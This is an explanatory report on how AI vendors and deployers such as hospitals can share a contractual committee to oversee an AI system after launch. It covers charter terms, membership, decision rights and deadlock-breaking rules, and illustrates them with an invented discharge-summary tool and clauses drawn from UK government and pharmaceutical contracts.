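# Joint vendor-deployer committees for overseeing AI systems after deployment

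## What a joint committee is and why two organisations would share one

A joint vendor-deployer committee is a standing body through which the vendor that supplies an AI system and the deployer that uses it oversee the system together. The deployer might be a hospital, bank or ministry, and the vendor usually controls the model. Their contract creates the committee, gives each side members on it and lists the questions it can settle. Lawyers often put these terms in a schedule to the contract, and that schedule is the committee's charter. The committee might consider a run of bad outputs, or a new model version that the vendor wants to release.

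EU law draws almost the same line between the two parties. Under the AI Act's definitions, set out in the European Commission's *Article 3*, a deployer is a person or body "using an AI system under its authority" for anything other than personal, non-professional purposes. The vendor is normally a "provider", meaning someone who develops a system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under their own name. These labels depend on what an organisation does, so a hospital that commissions a tool and runs it under the hospital's own name is both a provider and a deployer.

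Companies that outsource services have long overseen the work jointly with their suppliers, meeting to review delivery and performance. The law firm Morgan Lewis argues in its *AI & Outsourcing Series* that AI strains these arrangements because the technology may change over time and may make recommendations or decisions on its own.

Few joint AI oversight committees have published their terms, and the best documented is the Deployment Safety Board that Microsoft and OpenAI share. The argument for having such a committee therefore rests mainly on legal texts, law firms' commentary, guidance for hospitals and one survey of what model providers disclose. These sources give good reasons why vendors and deployers need each other, but none measures whether a committee makes a system safer.

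### An invented example

In an invented example that later sections also use, a hospital group's 200 doctors use a vendor's AI tool to draft discharge summaries. These letters tell a patient's family doctor what happened in hospital and which medicines the patient now takes. The tool drafts 10,000 a month, or 50 for each doctor, and a doctor reads, corrects and signs every one. The vendor runs the tool on its own servers and can change it overnight.

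*Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026) uses AI-drafted discharge summaries as one of its examples. Its main concern is accuracy, since the tool may invent a fact, get one wrong or leave one out. A missing allergy or a dangerous combination of medicines could lead to a treatment error. Even a correct summary can have a muddled timeline that slows down the doctor who has to check it.

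### What each side knows and controls

The vendor knows how it built the system, which tests it ran and what it changed last week. It can also compare faults across customers if it collects reports of them. A deployer such as a hospital has the patient's record, the doctor's corrections and, eventually, some information about what happened to the patient. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues, all but two of whom work for Google, likewise divide monitoring after launch between developers, who track the system's stability and any drift in its behaviour, and the organisations that adopt a clinical tool, which check whether it is safe in their workflow.

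According to *Recital 93* of the AI Act's explanatory text, as reproduced online by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, deployers of high-risk systems are "best placed to understand" how those systems are used in practice. They know the context and the people the system may affect, so they can spot risks that nobody foresaw during development.

The American Hospital Association's *Avoiding Missteps* describes a small error at Intermountain Health, a hospital system based in Salt Lake City. A nurse had written a note about housekeeping staff turning over a room, and a summarising tool reported that the care team had "cleaned the patient". The sentence is fluent and medically plausible, so a vendor looking only at outputs would have no reason to question it, but someone with the nurse's note would see the mistake at once.

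Monitoring needs information from both the vendor and the deployer. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists three kinds: data on where and how products incorporate a model, data on how people use those products, and data on incidents and effects. In the invented hospital group, the vendor would hold most of the first kind and the hospitals most of the third. Both would probably hold usage data, in formats that do not match.

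Neither side necessarily has the knowledge its position makes possible. The law firm Loeb led discussions with in-house lawyers at a summit in July 2026, and its *AI Contracting* (2026) reports that buyers too often meet vendors who cannot answer basic questions about their own products. Some vendors build on another company's model and may learn of changes to it late. Deployers also have gaps in their knowledge. *AI Safety in Health Systems* (Joyce, Economou and Silcox, 2026) points out that patients rarely see the clinical AI tools used on them, so they are less likely to report a fault or connect it with AI. It also finds that many health systems lack the expertise to anticipate the risks.

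The two organisations divide control of the tool differently from knowledge about it. The vendor decides which model runs and when it changes. The deployer decides who uses the tool, on which patients, and how carefully someone must check the results. According to Morgan Lewis' *Contracts for AI Agent Development and Implementation (Part 2)* (2025), vendors often want each side to be legally responsible for the processes it controls.

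That works well for a fault with one cause. But Mayer Brown's *Key Contract Issues in Agentic AI Implementation and Integration Deals* (2026), a law firm's guide to contracts for AI that carries out tasks on its own, warns that many causes of failure are not fully under any one party's control. Poor company data, an unwritten office rule and a third party's model change can all affect the same output. When two of them combine, neither side can find or fix the problem alone, which is the strongest reason for overseeing the system together.

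### How a system changes after launch

If the tool stayed as it was on the day the hospital group accepted it, a thorough test before launch might be nearly enough. It does not stay that way. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, sort the changes by where they happen:

- **The model.** The vendor may train it further, replace it, or compress it so that it runs more cheaply.
- **The system around the model.** The vendor may rewrite the standing instructions, adjust a safety filter, connect a new source of documents or a new tool, or route some requests to a different model.
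- **The surface.** The chatbot and the programming interface may behave differently under the same product name, or one model may take over from another in the middle of a session.

A product's name can stay the same while the model behind it changes. Abraham and Bucknall traced one identifier, "deepseek-chat" from the Chinese company DeepSeek, through ten documented releases in nineteen months. They also examined nine companies that offer their own models through a programming interface and found that none published enough for an outsider to verify that the model it serves is the one it tested. Their survey covered only public information. A deployer can negotiate for more, and a joint committee is one place to receive it.

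Other changes begin on the deployer's side. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues note that doctors ask a tool for different things and expect more of it as they get used to it, and that real questions often differ sharply from the ones in test sets. In the invented hospital group, a children's ward might start using the tool, or the hospitals might adopt a new template for nursing notes. The model would be the same and the vendor might not hear about the change, but the old test results would no longer cover the work the tool was doing.

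Suppose the vendor adjusts a filter that removes people's names from drafts, and the new filter also deletes some drug names from the allergy list in one summary out of 500. That makes 20 faulty drafts a month across the group, but a doctor who signs 50 summaries a month will see one only about every ten months, and will probably correct it as a one-off mistake. The hospitals could find the pattern by pooling their doctors' corrections, but only the vendor knows that the filter changed and when, and it has never seen the corrections.

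### Why a committee and not just a channel

The two organisations could pool that information without a committee. Joyce and colleagues, who drew on discussions with health systems, developers and regulators, ask for reliable two-way communication between hospitals and vendors, clear notice of version changes that may affect patients, and a defined process for handling safety concerns. A good contract and a monitored inbox could provide all three.

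A committee adds the power to decide. Once the hospitals and the vendor have worked out what the filter is doing, someone must choose whether to restore the old one, switch off the tool on some wards, or keep using it with an extra allergy check. Only the vendor can restore the filter, and only the hospitals can reorganise the checking. A committee with members from both sides and the authority to commit both can settle the matter in one meeting.

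Without a joint committee, the burden tends to fall on whoever signs the summary. *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that the American Medical Association objects to this, arguing that nobody should expect physicians to be the safeguard between clinical AI and patient harm when they don't control much of the tool's development and deployment.

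Mayer Brown describes the management of material changes to model versions, prompts and guardrails as "generally a joint process" when a client hires an integrator to build and connect AI tools for that client alone. But a vendor that sells one model to thousands of customers cannot easily give each of them a say over the next version, and a deployer with little bargaining power may only be notified of a change.

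### Four bodies that look similar

An **internal AI committee** has members from one organisation only. A well-known example is at CommonSpirit Health, a large American non-profit hospital system, and has 25 members from areas such as technology, clinical care, ethics and finance. AHA's *Avoiding Missteps* reports that the committee has rejected 17 proposed uses of AI. When CommonSpirit was renegotiating a contract for an AI scribe, which listens to a consultation and writes the notes, the committee dropped the vendor because it could not meet CommonSpirit's requirements on the use of patient data.

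*What's Holding AI Back?* (Wicklund, 2025) describes the same committee at an earlier stage, when it had roughly 30 members and met every two weeks. Its reasons for rejecting a tool included doubts about clinical benefit and worries about biased algorithms. CommonSpirit also monitors tools after approval, using a dashboard that shows how many are live and the risk from each (Becker's Hospital Review, *AI at CommonSpirit*). The committee is powerful, probably more so than many joint committees would be. As a customer, it can end a contract, but it has no authority inside the vendor to keep an old model running or change a filter.

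A **vendor's ethics board** has the opposite limitation. The vendor appoints it to advise on products or policies in general. It may influence what every customer receives, but no customer is entitled to a seat on it, and it may never hear about a problem with allergies in one hospital group.

An **independent review panel** consists of outsiders, such as the panel that DeepMind, Google's AI company, appointed to examine its health business. Outsiders can criticise more freely than people whose employers have a contract to protect, but they do not run the system and can normally only recommend changes to it.

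The **routine account meeting** is the easiest to confuse with a joint committee, because the same people may attend both. The vendor's account manager presents usage figures, the deployer raises open complaints, and they discuss renewal. National Law Review's *Updating the Boilerplate and Post-Signature Governance* (2026) recommends "regular business reviews" for managing an AI vendor, and separately lists escalation through "governance forums" among the contract's remedies. A business review can be frank and useful and still leave the vendor free to release the new version.

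### Testing a borderline case

Titles are no help here. Hackensack Meridian Health, a hospital network in New Jersey, has an AI Governance Steering Committee that covers vendors' tools as well as its own, from first idea to monitoring. It is part of the network's own governance and so counts as an internal AI committee. Three questions sort out most cases:

1. Do both the deployer and the vendor have members on the body?
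2. Does their contract give it at least one decision right, meaning a recognised power to settle a given kind of question?
3. Does that power continue after launch?

A joint committee includes both the vendor and the deployer, has power to make decisions about the system, and oversees it after launch. CommonSpirit's committee has power and monitors systems after launch, but has no vendor members. The user groups run by Epic, a large supplier of electronic health records, bring a vendor and its customers together, but Joyce and colleagues class them as a way of sharing lessons, which is different from making decisions about one hospital's system. In *Enterprise AI*, the non-profit Partnership on AI lists an Enterprise AI Steering Committee with a more mixed membership, including staff of Google, Microsoft and Salesforce and people from civil society. That committee is meant to develop best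 practices and does not oversee a particular system under a contract.

The question about launch rules out project boards. A hospital and a vendor may set up a shared board to decide whether a tool is ready, and dissolve it on the day the tool goes live. That board makes a real joint decision, but it will no longer exist when the filter changes. Under the same test, a routine monthly "service review" is a joint committee if the contract lets it hold back an update.

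### How thin the public record is

In 2026 the law firm Morgan Lewis listed "governance committees focused on AI oversight" among the rights that customers increasingly negotiate in outsourcing deals. The firm does not specify who sits on these committees, but it lists companies' own cross-functional AI committees separately, under governance beyond the contract, which suggests that the negotiated ones involve the supplier in some way. Morgan Lewis sells advice on such deals and does not say how many include these committees.

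Announcements of actual deals are even less informative. Becker's Hospital Review's *15 health systems that have signed enterprise AI deals in 2026* reports that Ardent Health, a Nashville hospital company, rolled out an AI documentation tool from the vendor Ambience Healthcare after a pilot in 17 specialties. The entry reports that documentation time fell by 45% and that clinicians each saved five hours a week, but it doesn't describe how the two companies oversee the tool. Internal committees are easier to study. Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's medical centre, publishes its committee's members and marks which of them can't vote.

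Confidentiality is probably part of the explanation. A hospital can publish its own committee's membership, but a joint committee's charter is usually part of a commercial contract that neither side has much reason to release. More of these committees may well exist than the public record shows, but outsiders can't tell how many there are or how often one has stopped an update.

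## How a joint committee is set up

The fullest public instructions for a committee shared by a customer and a supplier come from British government contracts, which were written for outsourced services rather than AI. They show what experienced public buyers think a committee's charter should contain, but they are not evidence that such committees work well.

The main template is the Cabinet Office's *Model Services Contract* (2023), meant for complex, high-risk services worth more than £20 million, including IT. Version 2.2 came out in February 2025. Its governance schedule, the UK Government's *Schedule 17 (Governance)* (2025), is in effect a charter for five boards. The public body that buys the service, called the authority in the contract, corresponds to the deployer, and the supplier corresponds to the vendor.

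### Legal basis and purpose

A committee needs a clause in the main contract, or either side can stop attending. The Home Office's *Model Services Contract* (2026), which the department signed with the consultancy PA Consulting in January 2026, has a one-sentence clause that obliges both parties to comply with the governance schedule.

The schedule then gives each board its own purpose and list of duties:

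| Board | Main work | Next level up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Service Management Board | Manages the service at senior level, reviews performance and makes the first attempt to settle disputes | Programme Board |
| Programme Board | Sets strategy, authorises optional services and takes matters the boards below could not settle | No higher board |
| Change Management Board | Assesses every change request and approves or rejects it | Programme Board, for changes with a significant impact |
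| Technical Board | Oversees standards and system design, and can allow exceptions to the standards | Programme Board |
| Risk Management Board | Decides which risks enter or leave the shared risk register | Programme Board, which receives the top five risks every month |

Five boards would be far too many for one AI tool. In the invented hospital group, the filter that deletes drug names from allergy lists is a performance problem, a change, a technical fault and a risk, so it could fall under four boards. The schedule lets the authority combine boards, and a hospital would probably want one.

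According to the UK Government's *Model Services Contract Guidance* (2025), the factors that determine how much governance a contract needs include its length, cost and risk, how new the service is, how critical it is to the buyer's work and how closely the two sides must cooperate. By those measures, a cheap AI tool can still need a serious committee, because it could harm a patient, for instance by omitting an allergy.

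### Members and their replacement

The schedule's annex has a blank grid for the names of each board's members. The grid follows the rule that every authority member should have a supplier counterpart "of equivalent seniority and expertise". This rule is useful for AI because it prevents a hospital's medical director from being paired with an account manager who has to refer every question to colleagues.

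The guidance adds that the boards should represent different stakeholders' viewpoints. It recommends that the senior responsible owner, the official accountable for the project's success, chair the Programme Board, and that senior users and technical staff sit on it.

A party that wants to replace one of its own members must notify the other in writing and get its agreement, which the other can't unreasonably withhold or delay. This keeps a vendor from quietly swapping an engineer for a salesperson. Neither party can use this rule to remove the other's members. But under the Home Office's main terms, the authority can tell the supplier to take a person off the work if it reasonably believes that person is unsuitable. The staffing terms give the supplier no equivalent power.

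### Chair, quorum, papers and minutes

The authority appoints the chair of all five boards. The chair arranges meetings, sets and circulates the agenda, follows up on agreed actions and makes sure decisions take effect. These duties give the chair considerable influence even without a casting vote, because a problem left off the agenda is unlikely to get a decision. The schedule contains no voting rule, so it is unclear what happens when the two sides disagree.

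A meeting is valid only if at least two people from each party attend. This protects both sides from decisions made in their absence, but it also lets either side prevent a meeting by staying away. To limit this, the schedule requires each party to ensure that its members make "all reasonable efforts" to attend. Any member who can't come should try to send a well-briefed delegate.

The chair must circulate the agenda in advance, but the schedule has no deadline for the papers. An AI committee needs one because members can't properly check a long evaluation report the night before a meeting.

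Minutes are due within seven working days, which is fine for a routine performance review. But the hypothetical tool drafts 10,000 letters a month, or more than 3,000 in that time, so if the committee decides to add an allergy check, the wards need that decision in writing the same day.

### How often to meet

The template leaves the frequency of meetings blank. The UK Government's *Schedule 21 (Governance)* (2023), a completed schedule from a contract on the older version 2.1, shows how one department filled it in:

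- The Change Advisory Board meets every working day.
- The boards for service review, commercial matters, project delivery and security meet monthly, or when something exceptional comes up.
- The planning board meets quarterly.
- The board for transition and exit meets at least fortnightly while the service is starting up or winding down.

The daily board is the most relevant to AI. It has members from both sides and is "the final authority" on whether a change may proceed towards live use, so it passes all three tests for a joint committee. A committee with that power has to meet often, because a vendor that releases changes every week can't wait for a quarterly meeting and will try to bypass the committee. The monthly service review in the same contract also covers the causes of serious incidents and trends in smaller ones, which might reveal a pattern in doctors' corrections.

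### Whether a board can bind the parties

The template does little to ensure that board members can commit their employers. Each party must only "endeavour" to send people who can make the relevant decisions or can reach someone who can. Under the main terms, each party also has a named representative with authority to act for it, and neither party can make commitments on the other's behalf. How firm a board's decision is therefore depends on the authority of the people who agreed to it.

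No board can change the contract by itself. Under the UK Government's *Schedule 18 (Change Control Procedure)* (2025), a contract change normally becomes binding when both parties have signed a Change Authorisation Note. Until then, the supplier must continue under the existing terms unless the authority agrees or requires otherwise.

The Change Management Board has members from both sides, but the same procedure gives the authority much more power to refuse changes than it gives the supplier. The authority can reject a proposed change "in its absolute discretion" unless a new law requires it, but must give written reasons. The supplier can refuse a change that the authority wants only if it reasonably believes the change would be illegal or would seriously increase health and safety risks, or if it can show that the change is technically impossible.

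A government department that spends more than £20 million on a service built for it can insist on these terms, but a hospital that buys a standard product from an AI vendor is one customer among many and should not expect to get them.

A hospital can copy the distinction between acting under a contract and changing it. The charter can list decisions the committee may make on its own, such as holding back an update or adding a check on some wards. Changes to the price or the promised level of service would still go to people with authority to sign a new agreement.

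### The levels above and below

Each party appoints a project manager to run the service from day to day. The two managers report to the Service Management Board, which passes disputes it can't resolve to the Programme Board. Disputes the Programme Board can't resolve go through the contract's formal dispute procedure. The supplier must keep providing the service while a dispute continues. There is also an annual review meeting.

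The template makes the Programme Board the point of escalation for the service, change and technical boards, but not for the Risk Management Board, which only sends reports. That would be a poor choice in an AI charter, because a serious risk may need a decision from senior people before anyone has a dispute or a change to discuss.

The general rules of the completed 2023 schedule provide for both parties to be on every board, but its annex lists no supplier members for the steering board, which hears matters that the service and project boards escalate. That makes the steering board an internal committee of the customer. A supplier could argue its case in the monthly service review but would have no seat on the board that decides escalated matters.

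### A lighter version with one board

Smaller contracts can use a much shorter template, such as *Call-Off Schedule 15 (Call-Off Contract Management)* from the Government Commercial Agency, the British government's central purchasing body. The schedule applies to individual orders, known as call-offs, under a general agreement for *Facilities Management and Security Services*.

The standard text creates a single Operational Board with members from both sides, who have counterparts of equal seniority and expertise. The board reviews the supplier's performance, and the buyer sets the agenda. The text sets no quorum, has no rule on minutes and gives the board no power over changes.

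The board has no decision right, so by the tests for a joint committee it is a routine account meeting. But the schedule has annexes where the parties can add further boards and the buyer can add its own requirements. Adding one sentence there to give the board power to hold back a major update would make it a joint committee. A small deployer may find this more realistic than negotiating the five-board version.

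### What an AI system adds

**The committee needs someone who can read evaluation results.** In the invented hospital group, suppose the vendor tests a new version on 1,000 summaries and the number without errors rises from 960 to 970. Among the 100 summaries from the children's ward, however, the number falls from 95 to 88. A hospital member without training in evaluation might approve the new version on the overall score. A trained member would ask for results by ward, notice the fall, and ask whether 100 cases are enough to show a real decline.

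That person also needs to know how much a test can prove. Mayer Brown points out that AI agents can give different outputs on different runs, so one successful test is not enough. The firm suggests acceptance tests that measure performance statistically on an agreed set of cases, with thresholds for accuracy and speed.

**The committee should include someone who speaks for the people affected.** The government guidance recommends senior users as board members, but the discharge tool's users are hospital doctors, so this leaves out the patients and family doctors who rely on the letters. A mistake that is easy to correct on the ward can be dangerous once the letter has gone out, and a patient representative could ask about that. The role should come with training and pay, since the papers will be technical and everyone else will attend as part of their job.

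**Rights to test results and logs.** Under the Home Office contract, the supplier must hand over relevant information within five working days of a request, unless doing so would cost more than a limit set by freedom of information law. This is a strong right, but a hospital can use it only if it knows what to request, and it would not know to request records of a filter change it had never heard of.

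The vendor therefore has to share some information without being asked. The Home Office contract requires the supplier to give three months' notice of new software and upgrades, except for security releases. A vendor might reasonably argue that a new filter setting or a rewritten instruction to the model is not an upgrade, so an AI charter should say that such changes also require notice.

Mayer Brown's list of what the customer should be able to access is closer to what an AI committee needs. It includes logs, the model's instructions, version identifiers, evaluation results and signs of performance drift. The firm also recommends specifying how long records are kept and in what format they are delivered, and having the access rights continue for a reasonable time after the contract ends.

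That advice is for companies that hire an integrator to build AI agents inside the company's own systems or its AI provider's. Mayer Brown notes that different terms would apply if the integrator also hosted the tools. The invented vendor runs the discharge tool on its own servers, so it holds most of the logs and may be less willing to share them. In return for the logs, the hospitals should have to share their doctors' corrections.

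**Confidentiality rules that leave room to report problems.** The Home Office contract lets the authority disclose the supplier's confidential information to Parliament, to other government bodies and to advisers or other people it engages, in most cases on a confidential basis. It can also do so where it reasonably thinks this is necessary for its public functions. A similar clause in a hospital contract would let a patient representative see the vendor's test results.

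The supplier's exceptions are narrower. Apart from legally required disclosures and a few special cases, it can share the authority's confidential information only with its auditors, its professional advisers and staff who work directly on the service and need the information. An engineer who learned about the missing drug names in a committee meeting might not be allowed to tell the vendor's central safety team, even though other hospitals could have the same fault. An AI charter should expressly allow members to report to their own organisation's board and safety staff.

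Committee members also need protection when they report to regulators. The Home Office contract forbids the supplier to retaliate against staff who in good faith report certain breaches, including breaches of the law, to the authority or to a "Prescribed Person", usually a regulator that can receive whistleblowers' reports. But a model can be dangerous without anyone having broken a law, and the contract protects only the supplier's staff. A joint committee's charter should extend the protection to every member and to safety concerns in general.

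### AI-specific committees on the public record

Public evidence for AI-specific joint committees in health, banking, government and defence is much weaker than it is for these general templates. For example, Mayer Brown describes joint control over model changes but does not name a client whose charter others could read.

Such a charter may still be public. British government contracts appear on procurement websites one document at a time, and a joint AI board could easily be described in a schedule with an uninformative title. The 2023 schedule, for example, gives the boards' powers and meeting times, but every member's name is redacted. Contracts made through the Government Commercial Agency's AI-specific purchasing system, which has its own order schedules, are a sensible place to look.

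### A charter for the hospital example

This charter is invented. It follows the government template where it fits, but combines the five boards into one, adds a patient representative and makes urgent meetings easier to hold.

| Item | Terms |
| --- | --- |
| Legal basis | This charter is a schedule to the contract, and both parties must comply with it. |
| Purpose | The committee oversees the discharge-summary tool while doctors use it, including its errors, its risks and changes to it. |
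| Hospital members | The medical director, a doctor who regularly uses the tool, and an analyst who can interpret test results. |
| Vendor members | The head of clinical products, the clinical safety lead, and the engineer responsible for the model. |
| Patient representative | The hospital group appoints and pays this person, who receives all papers and can speak on every item. |
| Chair | The medical director chairs. Any member can add an item to the agenda. |
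| Quorum | Two members from each side, or one from each side for an urgent meeting by phone. |
| Meetings | Monthly. Any member can call an urgent meeting, and Annex A lists events that require one. |
| Vendor's papers | Five working days before each meeting, the vendor sends a list of all changes to the model, filters and instructions, test results by ward, and relevant faults that other customers have reported. |
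| Hospital's papers | By the same deadline, the hospital group sends incident reports and a summary of doctors' corrections, without patients' names. |
| Access to records | Each side answers a member's request for logs or test results within five working days, or one if patients may be at risk. |
| Powers | The committee can hold back a major update, order a rollback or restrict the tool to certain wards. It can't change the price or the contract. Annex B covers updates and Annex C covers disagreements. |
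| Minutes | The chair circulates minutes within five working days, including any objections, and sends out urgent decisions the same day. |
| Confidentiality | Members can share papers in confidence with their own organisation's board and safety staff. Any member can report a safety concern to a regulator without permission, and neither party may penalise them for it. |
| Replacement | Each side can replace its own members with people of similar seniority and expertise, after written notice. |
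| Level below | One named manager on each side deals with daily problems and reports to the committee. |
| Level above | The two chief executives take matters that the committee can't settle. |
| Review | Both parties review this charter every year and after any serious incident. |

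## Who decides when the two sides disagree

Suppose the vendor in the hypothetical hospital example wants to release the version that scored better overall but worse on the children's ward, while the hospital members want to keep the old one. Both sides have read the same results, and neither will give way. The committee is in deadlock, meaning that it needs agreement and can't reach it. The British government template has no voting rule, so a charter for an AI tool needs its own way to break a deadlock.

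Drug companies have long written rules for who decides when partners disagree, because they often develop and sell medicines together under a joint steering committee. Most of the evidence here comes from their contracts and research on their alliances, and none of it concerns AI. The hospital examples and their figures are invented.

### Six possible rules

| Rule | How it works | What happens to the new version |
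| --- | --- | --- |
| Consensus | Every member has to agree. | It goes live or stays out, depending on the charter's default. |
| One vote per side | Each organisation's members settle on one position, and both organisations have to vote yes. | The same default applies, but no single member can block a decision. |
| Veto for one side | One organisation can stop a proposal but can't push through its own. | If the hospital group has the veto, the old version stays. |
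| Final say by subject | The charter names the side that decides each kind of question. | The hospital group decides if the question is clinical, and the vendor if it is technical. |
| Referral to chief executives | The two chief executives try to agree. | The default applies until they do. |
| Outside expert | An independent person, whom both sides chose in advance, decides. | The expert judges whether the tool has really become worse on the children's ward. |

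When a committee decides by consensus, the charter's rule for what happens without agreement gives one side a veto, even if the charter doesn't call it that. If a new version goes live unless the committee objects, the vendor's members can ensure the release goes ahead by refusing to object. If the version needs the committee's approval, the hospital's members can block it by withholding their agreement.

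If each side has one vote, either side can block a decision, but an individual member can't. Law Insider's *Common use of Steering Committee Clause in Contracts*, a collection of real clauses, includes a distribution agreement between the drug companies Sankyo and Cygnus that works differently. Their committee acts only when every member signs the minutes, so one person can stop a decision. Under that rule, the hospital vendor's clinical safety lead could refuse to sign off a version that colleagues wanted to release. With one vote per side, those colleagues could overrule the safety lead in private, and the hospitals might never hear about the doubt. The invented charter reduces this problem by requiring objections to be recorded in the minutes.

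When each side has three members, an ordinary majority vote will likely end in a three-to-three tie. The patient representative could break the tie, but the hospital group appoints and pays that person, so the vendor could reasonably object.

### Going up, going outside or dividing the subject

Committees commonly send deadlocks to more senior people, which is often slow. Sankyo and Cygnus' committee has to consider an issue for 30 calendar days before a member can take it to the companies' executives. The discharge tool would draft about 10,000 letters in that time. Under a contract in Law Insider's *Collaboration steering committee*, the Swiss drug manufacturer Lonza and a customer have a committee that meets twice a year and refers disputes to one senior executive on each side.

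Chief executives can commit money and trade one concession for another, which committee members often can't. But they know less about the children's ward than the committee does, and they may disagree too. Bass's *A practical solution to life sciences joint venture disputes*, published by the law firm Sidley, describes a hypothetical dispute in which the contract provides for escalation but there is "no real path past the CEOs."

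An outside expert could resolve these disagreements. An article for members of EACCNY, a transatlantic chamber of commerce in New York, argues that complex life-science agreements can benefit from standing dispute-resolution mechanisms, and gives the example of a collaboration with a joint steering committee. A standing expert would suit AI because they could learn the system before anything went wrong.

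Experts are most useful for questions of fact. On the children's ward, the number of error-free summaries fell from 95 to 88 out of 100, and an expert would ask which summaries changed. If the new version introduced errors into seven error-free summaries and corrected none of the others, a split that uneven would occur by chance only once in 64 times. If it introduced errors into 12 and corrected five, chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in seven. Both cases give the same totals, but the second is much weaker evidence of a decline. Experts are less help in deciding how much extra risk on one ward is worth accepting for better letters everywhere else.

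Dividing the final say by subject avoids some deadlocks. Orphan Medical and Celltech agreed that Celltech's committee members would have the final say on registering, marketing and selling a drug within Celltech's territory. Orphan Medical's members would have the final say on development and manufacture, and on sales elsewhere. If the company without the final say believed in good faith that a decision could materially affect its rights or obligations, both companies had to make reasonable efforts to limit the effect.

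One clause in Law Insider's *Decision of the hearing officer* gives a licensee the final say on operational matters that relate "solely" to its own territory. AI updates are harder to divide this way. Almost no change to the discharge tool would concern only the vendor or only the deployer. The filter that cuts drug names from allergy lists, for instance, is both a technical and a clinical matter. A charter should say which side decides such mixed questions, or the two sides will argue about whether the filter is a technical or a clinical matter instead of discussing the allergy list itself.

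### A chief executive with limited powers

The American biotech company Xencor and the German drugmaker Boehringer Ingelheim combined several of these rules in one clause, which also appears in Law Insider's collection. Boehringer had the factory, so the arrangement somewhat resembles a deployer's relationship with a vendor that runs the servers. The clause works as follows:

1. A company that wants the committee to meet describes the dispute in writing and proposes a solution.
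2. Each company appoints three executives, who share a single vote. Both companies have to agree.
3. If they can't, the two chief executives try to settle the matter in good faith. Anything they agree is final.
4. If they also fail, Xencor's chief executive decides, after considering Boehringer's position. This applies to disputes about the product or the process for making it, but not to those about Boehringer's factory or its manufacturing schedule.
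5. Xencor's chief executive can't require Boehringer to take on expenses or obligations that the agreement doesn't contemplate. Nobody can use the procedure to amend the agreement.

Arbitration remains available for any matter that the chief executives did not settle by mutual agreement. This gives Boehringer some protection against a decision that Xencor's chief executive makes alone, and both companies a way to resolve disputes about the factory.

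A hospital could copy much of this clause. Its chief executive would have the last word on what the tool does to discharge letters, and the vendor would keep control of its servers and general release schedule. But keeping an old model running for one customer costs the vendor money, so the chief executive could not order this under the limit on new costs unless the contract already required it. A hospital that borrows the clause should therefore write that duty into the contract, and agree a price for it, before any dispute arises.

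An agreement can also give one company the final say on every subject. Under a clause from an agreement between Seres and MedImmune, in another Law Insider collection, the committee first seeks unanimity, and one party decides if it can't agree. The public copy leaves that party's name blank, so outsiders can't tell which company decides.

### Research on drug companies' committees

Most of this research concerns non-equity alliances, in which companies work together under a contract without buying shares in each other or forming a joint company. An AI vendor and its customer usually have this kind of relationship.

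*Mechanisms of hybrid governance* (Reuer and Devarakonda, 2016) analysed biopharmaceutical alliances and argued that partners are more likely to set up a committee when they have to adapt to events together. A related study in Devarakonda's dissertation, *Administrative mechanisms in alliance governance*, found that a committee was more likely when one partner could appropriate the other's technology, when technological uncertainty was greater, and when the partners needed to coordinate closely. The last two conditions fit an AI tool well, since the model changes after launch and the hospital has to adjust its checking when it does.

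Tseng and Lien (2024), in *When friends are near foes*, studied 470 non-equity alliances in the American biopharmaceutical industry. Companies were more likely to set up a committee when their rivals were near their partner, where secrets might leak. This link depended on how broad the collaboration was, but not on how heavily the partners relied on each other.

Devarakonda and Reuer (2018), in *Knowledge sharing and safeguarding in R&D collaborations*, found that committees help knowledge flow between partners within the agreed scope of the work. Committees also protect against misuse of that knowledge, particularly when a partner has both the motive and the ability to misuse it. This is encouraging for AI, because a vendor may fear that its test results will reach a competitor, and a hospital may fear that the vendor will train other products on its doctors' corrections. However, this evidence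 is about protecting companies' secrets and does not cover effects on patients.

*Hybrid administrative interfaces*, by Hanisch, Reuer and colleagues (2024), is the study closest to the problem of deadlock. It distinguishes between delegation, where the contract gives authority to the committee, and reversion, where authority over a disputed matter passes to one partner. Xencor's clause provides for both. The study's analysis of biopharmaceutical alliances supported the predictions that partners delegate more when they have more to coordinate, and that they provide for reversion when a stalemate would be costly.

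By that logic, an AI charter needs a tie-break for urgent safety questions, because the system produces more letters with missing allergies every day the committee is deadlocked. Slow decisions may also damage the relationship. *Disentangling Alliance Management Processes* (Walter, Lechner and Kellermanns, 2008) studied 106 organisations in alliances and found worse results where decision-making was more "recursive", roughly meaning that people kept revisiting the same decision. It found no significant link between performance and either openness or procedural rationality.

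Which partner makes the final decision depends partly on money. Supplementary work for *The Control of Technology Alliances* (Lerner and Merges, 1998) counted 25 kinds of control right in biotech alliances, such as the right to manufacture the product or shelve the project. Research companies in a stronger financial position signed away fewer of these rights, even after adjusting for the year of the deal. A small hospital negotiating with a large AI vendor would probably have to give up more control for the same reason.

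There are good reasons not to transfer all this directly to AI:

- A drug alliance usually concerns a particular product, while an AI vendor's customers often share one model, so one customer's veto can affect the others.
- Developing a drug takes years, and a vendor can change a filter overnight. A month of negotiation that is tolerable in the first case is dangerous in the second.
- Partners choose to have committees, often because they expect trouble. Comparing alliances with and without one therefore can't easily isolate the committee's effect.

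Contracts are also limited evidence of who decides. Reuer and Klijn (2018), in *Governance of Hybrid Organizations*, call a contract a useful "fossil record" of what partners designed and intended. A researcher can find a veto in a contract without learning whether anyone used it.

### Formal and real authority

In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguished formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. A person who has the right to decide but knows too little to use it has formal authority without real authority. Alliance researchers, including Hanisch and colleagues, cite the paper.

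In their model, a principal and an agent choose among projects, some of which would be disastrous. Either may put effort into learning which is which. A principal who learns enough picks the best project. Otherwise the principal accepts the agent's proposal, which looks like rubber-stamping from the outside but is rational, because a random choice would be dangerous and the agent's favourite is better on average than doing nothing.

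With the hospital group as principal and the vendor as agent, the hospital group's expected gain is:

**E × B + (1 − E) × e × α × B − the cost of finding out**

Here E is the chance that the hospital group learns enough to choose for itself, and e is the chance that the vendor does. B is the hospital group's gain from its own best option. The last term, α, is the share of that gain, from 0 to 1, that the hospital group still gets when the vendor chooses.

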